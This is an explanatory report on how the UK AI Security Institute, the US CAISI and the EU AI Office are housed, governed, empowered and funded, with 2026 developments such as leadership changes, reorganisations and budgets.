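# Government AI Safety Offices: How Public Bureaucracy Shapes Their Power to Set and Enforce Standards

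## What government AI safety offices are and what powers they have

A government AI safety office is a public body, usually a small one, that tests advanced AI models, writes standards for them or enforces rules on the companies that build them. Britain announced the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in late October 2023. The United States followed soon afterwards with an office in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the EU AI Office in January 2024. The offices differ most in their powers. AISI and CAISI work with companies by voluntary agreement and cannot order them to do anything, whereas the EU AI Office supervises companies under the EU AI Act and can fine them.

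### Why governments set them up

The British government gave its reasons for creating the institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the foreword, the minister, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. DSIT was concerned about disinformation, biased advice, cyberattacks, help with chemical weapons and, as some experts feared, people losing control of advanced systems altogether. Donelan acknowledged that the existence of some of these risks was contentious.

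DSIT argued that a state body was needed to fill gaps in what companies and governments knew about advanced AI. Most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them. Those companies shared no common standard of quality or consistency, and nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. Companies also could not answer some questions themselves, such as whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, because the answer depends on very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Competition law and trade secrets limited what rival firms could tell one another, so DSIT offered the institute as a trusted go-between. Ministers also needed to understand the technology before they could write sensible rules for it.

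All of these are reasons for a government to know more about AI, but none of them requires a power to stop a company from doing something, and DSIT did not ask for one. It wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. DSIT's caution about the science was another reason for these limits. It warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a system can do, or to show that its safeguards work, so certifying systems as safe on that basis would have overstated what the tests could show.

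The EU, by contrast, created its office to help carry out a law. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, that EU legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024 to make the single market work better, protect people against harmful effects of AI and support innovation. The Act sets duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many kinds of task. The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, some months before the Act entered into force, to supervise these makers.

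### Evaluating, setting a standard and enforcing a rule

The Associated Press reporter Garance Burke compared AI safety work to car safety in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the United States, one agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards. For AI, governments have mostly split these jobs up, and an office may do one of them without the others.

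An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. AISI published one on 1 December 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI's staff spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated computer network belonging to a fictional research company. Two models from the American company OpenAI broke through it the first time AISI used it, one of them in just over five hours and with no human help. The simulation had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks, so the result does not show how the same models would fare against a guarded company. AISI nonetheless called its findings a lower bound on the models' abilities, because they had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before. The evaluation produced knowledge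 about the models but put no duty on OpenAI.

A standard is a published specification or method that others can follow and that an outsider can check them against. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works largely through voluntary standards. On 24 November 2026 it released draft guidance on how to run evaluations, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and anyone may comment until 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using it.) NIST is writing guidance here, not running the evaluations itself, and a laboratory that ignores the final text will break no rule.

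Of the three main offices, only the EU AI Office has enforcement powers, meaning the legal authority to demand information, order changes or impose fines. It can request evaluations of a general-purpose model, issue warnings and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

Enforcement depends on the other two jobs. To fine a company, a regulator needs a rule or standard setting out what the company should have done, and may need a test to show that it fell short. The other two jobs don't depend on enforcement. AISI can test a model and publish the result without a regulator's backing, and the finding may still influence people who have power. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November about the growing risks, and he had the letter published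 the next day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that, in response, he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, called for an international agreement, and asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute. This kind of influence is limited, since even a prime minister relying on AISI's expertise could only ask companies to cooperate.

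### The three main offices

AISI grew out of a temporary team that the British government first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the frontier models it studied (the most capable models at a given time). In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that the Prime Minister had announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute. The institute opened on 2 November, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the change as making the taskforce permanent. DSIT gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, conducting and sponsoring basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

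Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* includes Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change", but also states that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things the institute would probably test for. The new name therefore came with a narrower brief, at least on paper. But the institute did not drop manipulation and persuasion, which the founding paper also listed, and has since published a large study of how AI models persuade people. The renaming also brought new work, chiefly a team working with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

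The American office has changed its name twice. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported that the White House announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI in the autumn of 2023. In June 2025 President Trump's Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". By October 2026 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of Executive Order 14434. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the order required the whole executive branch to write "super intelligence"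 for the same technologies it had previously called AI. The abbreviation CAISI is still more familiar than CAISSI.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission in a statement published that week in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His group wants a strong office, so it had reason to present the news favorably. The task lists partly support him. Commerce kept the testing for national security risks, emphasizing what it called demonstrable risks, namely cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the work of helping industry write voluntary standards. It also told the office to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries for hidden weaknesses, and CAISI has since examined GLM-5.2,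 a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The 2026 renaming changed even less. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that appears on both lists but has no counterpart in AISI's founding paper. The same small office therefore examines the products of American AI companies and argues the companies' case against foreign regulators, most obviously the EU AI Office.

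The EU AI Office has the widest remit. Besides supervising general-purpose models, it writes guidelines, leads the drafting of a code of practice for model providers, works with the European standards bodies, commissions safety research and represents the Commission in international forums. Under the Act, it is a function of the Commission with no separate legal existence, so its powers over companies are the Commission's. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are exclusive. The Act imposes extra duties, including model evaluation and risk assessment, for models "with systemic risk", which qualify by reaching a defined level of capability or because the Commission designates them. For most other AI systems, such as software that banks or police forces use, authorities in the member states enforce the rules, and the Office mainly supports them.

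| Office | Parent body | Legal form | Main tasks | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | DSIT from 2023; in July 2026 the government announced a move to the Cabinet Office | Directorate of a government department, with no statute of its own | Evaluations, safety research, advice to ministers, exchange of information | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, within the Department of Commerce | Office that the executive created; a bill to put it into law was before Congress in June 2026 | Evaluations of American and foreign models, guidelines, help with voluntary standards | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
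| EU AI Office | European Commission | Part of the Commission, which set it up by a decision of January 2024; powers under the AI Act | Supervision of general-purpose models, guidelines, codes of practice, research | Can request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines |

Two offices in the table faced changes to their departmental or legal status in 2026. On 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the government would break up DSIT and transfer responsibility for the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. In October, AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a US House committee had advanced a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law.

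Other governments followed the British and American example more than the European one. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. Singapore gave the role that year to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea launched an institute at a state electronics laboratory in November 2024, and Canada announced one the same month. India announced an institute in January 2025, planned as a network of universities and other partners, and Australia said in November 2025 that it would open one early in 2026. All six governments planned these bodies as centres for research, testing and advice, and gave them no power to fine anyone. The names and hosts given here are the founding ones and may have changed, since governments often rename and move such offices.

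### What an office needs in order to do its job

An office's ability to do its work depends only partly on its legal form. Its capacity has five components. The mandate is the set of tasks its government has given it. Money pays for staff and computing power for tests. People are the specialists who can design hard tests and interpret the results. Access means being able to examine companies' models, ideally before public release, and having the information needed to understand the test results. Authority is the legal power to make companies comply.

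An office can have a lot of one of these and little of another. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, but it has no authority. CAISI's mandate ranges from biological weapons to the state of international competition in AI, but the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year. Legal authority also guarantees little in practice. The AI Act required all 27 member states to name their enforcement authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025. The following March, Marcelin found only eight contact points on the Commission's list.

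A government office has advantages that a company or university would struggle to match. Parliament or Congress can give it legal authority, and its staff can work with classified information. It answers to voters through ministers, which gives its findings a legitimacy that a company's tests of its own products lack. It can also communicate directly with policymakers, as AISI's letter to Burnham showed.

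Being part of government also constrains these offices. Public pay scales are fixed far below what AI companies offer, budgets usually come a year at a time, and rules on hiring, buying and publishing slow the work down. AISI tells recruits that it has a special structure that lets it "operate like a startup", which suggests that they expect government offices to be slow. Political control makes an office accountable, but it also lets a new minister rename the office, change its remit or move it to another department.

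## Choosing where the office sits and what law it rests on

A government that sets up an AI safety office must choose a department to house it and a legal basis for it. The legal basis can be a statute, an act of the executive such as a presidential order, or just a minister's decision, and it determines who can change the office later and how quickly. The choice of department determines whom the office answers to, what other goals that superior has, and how many people a test result must pass through before it reaches someone who can act on it.

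### Who can rename, move or close an office

An office that rests on a minister's decision is the quickest kind to create and the quickest to undo. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI in a speech, with effect that day (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Parliament had no vote, though in *Letter AI Security Institute* Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute and to place a copy of the letter in their libraries.

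Andy Burnham moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office with another announcement, made on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. A British prime minister can rearrange departments without a vote. A transfer needs a formal order only when legislation has given a power to a particular minister, and no legislation gives AISI any powers. At the end of November, the institute still had DSIT's name on its website.

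Such speed has drawbacks. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned after the July changes that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that creating a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. That estimate is for whole departments, and Hogarth was defending his own staff. But a small office whose specialists could earn much more elsewhere has more to lose from departures than most offices do.

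CAISI also rests on executive action, although Congress created its parent body, NIST, by statute. One administration set CAISI up and the next chose to keep it. The Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025 with a press statement and could fold it into the rest of NIST in much the same way. Congress could resist by attaching conditions to NIST's money or passing a law, but it would be reacting to a decision the executive had already made.

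An office with its own statute, such as Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, continues to exist and keeps its duties until the legislature changes the law. This makes it harder for a hostile minister to repeal those duties, but also harder for a friendly one to update them when legislators wrote them around one year's AI models.

| Legal basis | Example | Who can rename or move the office | Who can close it | How fast |
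|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision by a minister or prime minister | AISI | The responsible minister or the prime minister | The same people | A day to announce, months to carry out |
| Executive act | CAISI | The Commerce Secretary or the president | The same people, unless Congress passes a law to stop them | A day to announce |
| Executive act, with powers in a separate law | EU AI Office | The Commission | The Commission can reorganise the unit, but only new EU legislation can remove the powers | Months for the unit, often years for the law |
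| Statute of its own | Ofcom; CAISI, if a pending bill passes | Mostly the legislature, though ministers may control details | The legislature | Months to years |

### Bureaucratic autonomy

Political scientists have long asked how much an agency's legal basis protects its bureaucratic autonomy, which is its ability to act on its own judgement when its political superiors would prefer otherwise.

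Daniel Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, studied American executive agencies between 1862 and 1928 and concluded that law alone did not make them autonomous. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained autonomy after they developed aims distinct from those of the politicians above them, skills unmatched elsewhere in government, and a good reputation among many different outside groups. Politicians then deferred to them because overruling them would have been politically damaging. On this account, an agency can become more autonomous without any change to its statute.

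Terry Moe was more pessimistic in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). The groups that win a fight over a new agency know that they may lose the next election, so they tie the agency down with detailed rules that will outlast their time in power. Their opponents, whose agreement is usually needed, ask for features that will hamper the agency. Presidents want agencies they can direct. Nobody in this bargain puts an effective agency first, so Moe's argument gives reason to doubt that a statute will make an office work well.

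David Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) examines agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. Agencies that presidents set up by executive action tended to be easier for presidents to control than those Congress created by law, and agencies with more insulation from the president tended to last longer. CAISI fits the first finding better than the second. A new administration changed its name, remit and leadership without asking Congress, but so far has not closed it.

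An office has influence when its superiors listen to it, and autonomy when it can act against their wishes. It can have one without the other, as happened in both Britain and the United States in 2026.

### CAISI loses two directors

On paper, CAISI's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. In April 2026 the White House reached past the people in between. Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had led CAISI for four days when the White House removed him, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article puts the removal down partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety work, so the publication is not neutral about whether CAISI should be strong.)

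Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary, replaced Burns. He resigned in July after about three months, while Washington was rethinking how it oversees frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). But a Commerce official said the department had understood the appointment as interim from the outset (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent one within weeks. The office still had none in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. If the official was right, Fall's departure does not suggest a quarrel, but Commerce had relied on temporary heads for its main AI office since April.

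### CAISI's part in the Mythos and Fable decisions

The clearest evidence of CAISI's weak position is the government's handling of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, meaning legal limits on supplying a technology to foreigners. Although the decision concerned CAISI's subject and was made by its own department, Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence.

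CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Politico listed seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response to Mythos, and none was from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who then pressed Commerce to work with the company on reopening access. CAISI also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

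This account rests largely on anonymous sources and press reports, and a test result can shape a briefing without leaving a public trace, so CAISI may have mattered more than it seemed to. Either way, no federal official or company had a legal duty to listen to CAISI, so its evidence counted only as far as someone powerful chose to use it.

### The move towards the White House

On 12 October the Singapore broadcaster CNA carried a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, at about the time Burns lost his job. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked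 CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a formal order or a change in the law.

Critics see a loss of independence and told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, pointed to the national security officials Trump has put in charge of AI. He argued that the administration is treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

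The opposing view is that CAISI had little independence worth protecting and was too far from policy decisions. A White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI policy because of coordination problems with Commerce. Others told the Associated Press that the move might bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

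The Mythos episode gives this second view some support, because the arguments took place in the White House. But distance was only part of the trouble. Fall had already been briefed and was meeting the company, yet his office's work seems to have changed little. Working in the White House makes it more likely that someone will listen, but it does not oblige anyone to. It also separates three leaders from the testers whose results they are supposed to pass on. The move does not explain CAISI's silence, however, because the office had stopped publishing its model assessments in June, months earlier.

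### AISI's closeness to the Prime Minister

AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, and it also moved closer to the head of government in 2026. Unlike CAISI's move, AISI's was public. Burnham's government published a fact sheet and named the new department, and he gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. The Cabinet Office now also has an AI Taskforce, which sits in the new office that serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Members of Parliament could and did question the arrangement. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* describes the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asking Burnham in September about a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI.

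The institute had a link to Downing Street before the move. In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Under the terms in the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI. Such a personal link is fragile. Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the AI Taskforce, but the government had yet to choose a new adviser for the Prime Minister.

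The letter that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November shows how much reach the institute now has. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, quotes parts of it. The directors wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They said current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they knew of no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

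Burnham repeated that conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. The prime minister's office then announced that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

It is less clear how much the letter changed Burnham's mind. The commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* agree that his position shifted, and the Financial Times judged that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. But a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had taken services offline just before the letter arrived, and Tom Ough of UnHerd attributed the shift to both the attack and the letter.

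The letter is also evidence of influence but not of autonomy, because it was made public at Burnham's request, as his own office's correspondence. The directors' warning suited a prime minister who wanted to lead an international agreement. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed him, about a company he was courting or a government system he had approved. No such case has yet become public.

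Transformer says AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, citing its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. It notes that the companies' documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Where the offices sit in government cannot fully explain these differences, because AISI also has several times CAISI's money and staff.

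### Whether AISI should have a statute

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. A LabourList opinion article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), complained that the government had introduced no bill by December 2025 and proposed AISI as the regulator because it already had the expertise.

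The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the opposite arrangement. It called for a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator could halt training or block a release.

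The two proposals differ on how the power to punish companies would affect a testing body. If AISI did both the testing and the enforcement, there would be no need to build a second team of scarce specialists, and the regulator would understand the tests it relied on. But a company may show less to a tester that can fine it, and AISI has gained its access through trust. The founding paper stressed that the institute was not a regulator, which made that trust easier to win. Keeping the jobs apart protects the relationship, but the regulator then depends on another body's evidence and may not get it in time.

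Neither plan would have solved the problem AISI faced in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount that the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. They note that giving AISI a legal right to see models would require legislation. A British law could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but an American company could still obey its own government first and release the model in Britain later.

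A statute could also protect AISI itself, by making it a public body that no prime minister could move or rename by announcement. This is separate from giving it powers over companies, and it has received little public debate. AISI would probably lose some of its closeness to Downing Street, which is now the main source of its influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, and they too say that widening its mandate would need a deliberate political decision. The measures that the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) did not include a statute for AISI. Narayan promised there to "legislate wherever necessary", but the law under discussion was a cybersecurity bill.

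### The EU AI Office and the Commission

The EU AI Office looks safest on paper because the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council wrote its tasks into a regulation, the AI Act. Removing those tasks would require an amending law, which the Commission would have to propose and the Parliament and Council would have to pass, so no single politician could change the Act alone, as Kyle changed AISI's name.

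The Office has less legal protection than the powers it uses, because the Act gives those powers to the Commission and leaves the Commission free to organise itself. The Commission can therefore replace the Office's director, reassign its staff or move it between departments. The Commission's members would also decide any fine, and they negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based. If an official recommended a large fine during a trade dispute, the members could weigh it against their trade goals.

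Member states have sometimes put technical work in separate agencies instead. The European Medicines Agency, for example, has its own founding regulation and management board, but while it assesses medicines, the Commission formally authorises them. One reason is that, since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the institutions can delegate to separate bodies. That limit would constrain a fully independent EU regulator for AI, but not an office inside the Commission, which lacks such independence.

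### Proposals to change CAISI's position

The most advanced American remedy is the AI Security and Innovation Act, a June bill that would write CAISI into law. It would keep CAISI's tasks roughly as they are and modestly increase its funding. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do much the same work "a little bit better". A future secretary could not abolish the office by press statement, and the added stability might help with hiring.

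The Act would not have protected Burns from dismissal, however, because a law that creates an office does not by itself stop the White House from dismissing its director. Congress could try to add such protection, but the Supreme Court has made this difficult for agencies with a single head. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down a rule that shielded the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. The Act also would not require companies or officials to act on CAISI's findings. The full House had not yet voted on the bill when the House Science Committee finished with it, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

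The Great American AI Act is more ambitious and further from passing. Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the June bill, drafted the act with Democrat Lori Trahan, but they had not introduced it by the summer. Most Democrats objected to a passage that would override state AI laws, and the two turned to passing parts of the act separately. One part would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors that frontier companies would have to hire. This would give CAISI its first real power over the industry, but companies could still ignore the auditors' advice, and CAISI would still answer to the Commerce Secretary.

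Moving CAISI out of NIST is a separate remedy, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would only have the government study it. The study would consider moving CAISI elsewhere within Commerce or making it a standalone agency there, and whether it needs more authority and money. A shorter chain of command might get CAISI's findings to the secretary sooner, but leaving would distance it somewhat from NIST's long reputation as a neutral measurer, the kind of asset Carpenter thought agencies depended on.

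Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing a growing industry's products. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the State Department knows diplomacy, and the Department of War knows military uses. Any of them would avoid Commerce's conflict but introduce another. The Department of War, for instance, buys AI and would probably keep more of the results secret. Transformer reported in the summer that no such move was near. Since then the White House has begun to bring CAISI's leaders closer to itself without waiting for the study or the bill.

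Outside Congress, demands have focused on binding rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for safety standards that the government, not the companies, would set and enforce (ARI, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026, in Greek). Either proposal would give some government office more to do, but Congress would still have to choose the office and decide how far the White House could direct it.

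### Signs of a badly placed office

Outsiders can often tell that an office is in the wrong place from how the government handles a crisis. If ministers or officials restrict a model and the head of the testing office had no part in the decision, the office is too far from power or has no right to be heard. Outsiders can also check whether the office's evidence arrived before the decision, since later evidence cannot have informed it.

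Vacancies are a warning sign that takes longer to appear. One short tenure may have a private cause, but a director's post that stays empty for months suggests either that the government does not value the job or that good candidates doubt they would be in control. Reporting lines that differ from the official chart are more serious, because legislators may be unable to summon the person who gives the orders to explain them. So is a second task that conflicts with the first, such as defending an industry abroad while testing its products at home.

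A change of name is a poor guide by comparison, since AISI and CAISI both kept most of their testing work when they were renamed. Easy access to a president or prime minister can also mislead, because it may depend on one adviser who can leave, or on findings that the leader happens to welcome. An observer learns more from what the office can do once its findings become inconvenient.

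## Funding the office

Testing advanced AI takes specialists and computing power, which an office has to arrange well in advance. How far ahead it can plan depends on how it is funded. The US government sets CAISI's budget every year, the UK government sets AISI's for several years at a time, and the EU AI Office is funded from a seven-year EU budget that the EU institutions divide up annually.

### Yearly appropriations in the United States

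CAISI depends on an appropriation, money that a legislature grants a public body, usually for one year. The president sends Congress a request, committees in both chambers write spending bills, and the chambers must then pass the same text. CAISI has no account of its own and is funded from NIST's account for laboratory research, which also funds quantum science and biotechnology. The bill to write CAISI into law is an authorisation, a law that sets up a programme and states how much it may receive but supplies no money.

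Congress usually passes its annual spending bills late. The 2026 fiscal year began on 1 October 2025, but the House passed the bill covering NIST on 8 January and the Senate on 15 January, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). In the meantime, the government shut down for 43 days and then ran on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies to the previous year's spending and bars new projects. Congress normally lets NIST keep unspent research money after the year ends, so a late bill delays CAISI's work more than it reduces its funding. Federal officials may not commit money Congress has not yet granted, so CAISI ordinarily cannot hire people or sign a computing contract based on an expected budget.

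The 2026 deal gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI. The deal also restricted reprogramming, or using money for a purpose other than the one Congress approved. Agencies needed Congress's consent before reprogramming funds to create or end a programme, move an office, or cut a programme's staff or money by more than 5%. This protects CAISI from a hostile secretary but also slows any effort by a supportive one to enlarge it.

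One advantage of yearly votes for the office is that Congress can reject cuts the White House proposes. The White House had asked for deep cuts to NIST in 2026, and Congress refused them.

### Spending reviews in Britain

The British Treasury fixes departments' budgets for several years at once in a spending review. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028/29 and capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029/30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI would receive £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan.

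In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The £240 million is the total for those four years. The announcement therefore meant a cut of about 9% from 2025/26 to 2026/27, before inflation. DSIT said the money would maintain current operations. Commentators often quote the £240 million beside the annual budget of about £66 million, as an opinion article in Mint does, which makes it easy to mistake the two for separate funds.

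With four years of budget figures, AISI can plan staffing and research in a way that CAISI cannot, but the money is not guaranteed. DSIT described the figures as a guide and said it would move money away from programmes that underspent or performed poorly. Parliament still votes on each department's cash every year. The Treasury lets departments carry some unspent money forward under a scheme called Budget Exchange, which DSIT used in 2025/26 to move £180 million for EU programmes into later years. An office that hires more slowly than planned might keep its money this way, or lose it to another programme that ministers prefer. The break-up of DSIT adds further uncertainty because the government is now dividing the departmental budget that included AISI's allocation.

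A long settlement can also go out of date. The 2025 review came before Mythos and the security incidents of 2026, and the Treasury responded before the next review. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October, and the Budget on 28 October included it. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, although the same statement specified three years for a £23 million grant to the AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year.

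The trade body techUK had also asked for more AISI funding in its own submission, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Companies get expert testing from AISI and face no penalties from it, so industry support for its funding is weak evidence of whether they would welcome a better-funded regulator.

### The EU budget

The EU agrees a seven-year spending framework with ceilings for each broad area, and the European Parliament and the Council adopt a budget for each year within it. The current framework ends in 2027. The Commission's funding is therefore more predictable than an American agency's, but a new task that arises partway through a framework has to compete for money already allocated. The Commission can move limited amounts between budget lines on its own, but larger transfers need the approval of Parliament and the Council.

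The European AI Office was created in the fourth year of the EU's seven-year budget framework. The most often cited figure for its funding, €46.5 million, dates from its creation, and the Commission reportedly drew the money largely from existing budgets. This was a starting sum, not a yearly budget. It is also a poor guide to the cost of supervision, because the Office's staff are Commission employees and the Commission pays for much of the Office's research through wider programmes. The Office therefore received enforcement powers over general-purpose models without a dedicated, permanent source of income.

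### Comparing the three budgets

Some comparisons put CAISI's budget at one-sixth of AISI's and others at one-eighth, mostly because some count a loan and others don't. In addition to its $10 million appropriation, CAISI received $10 million, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. Counting half the loan brings CAISI's 2026 budget to $15 million.

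At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, about $1.34 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times the larger CAISI figure of $15 million, which Transformer used when it wrote that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 is about $81 million, or eight times CAISI's appropriation alone.

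| Office and period | Budget | In dollars | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, appropriation | Up to $10 million | $10 million | A ceiling |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, with loan | $15 million | $15 million | The loan ended with the fiscal year |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027, request | $27 million | $27 million | Needs Congress's agreement |
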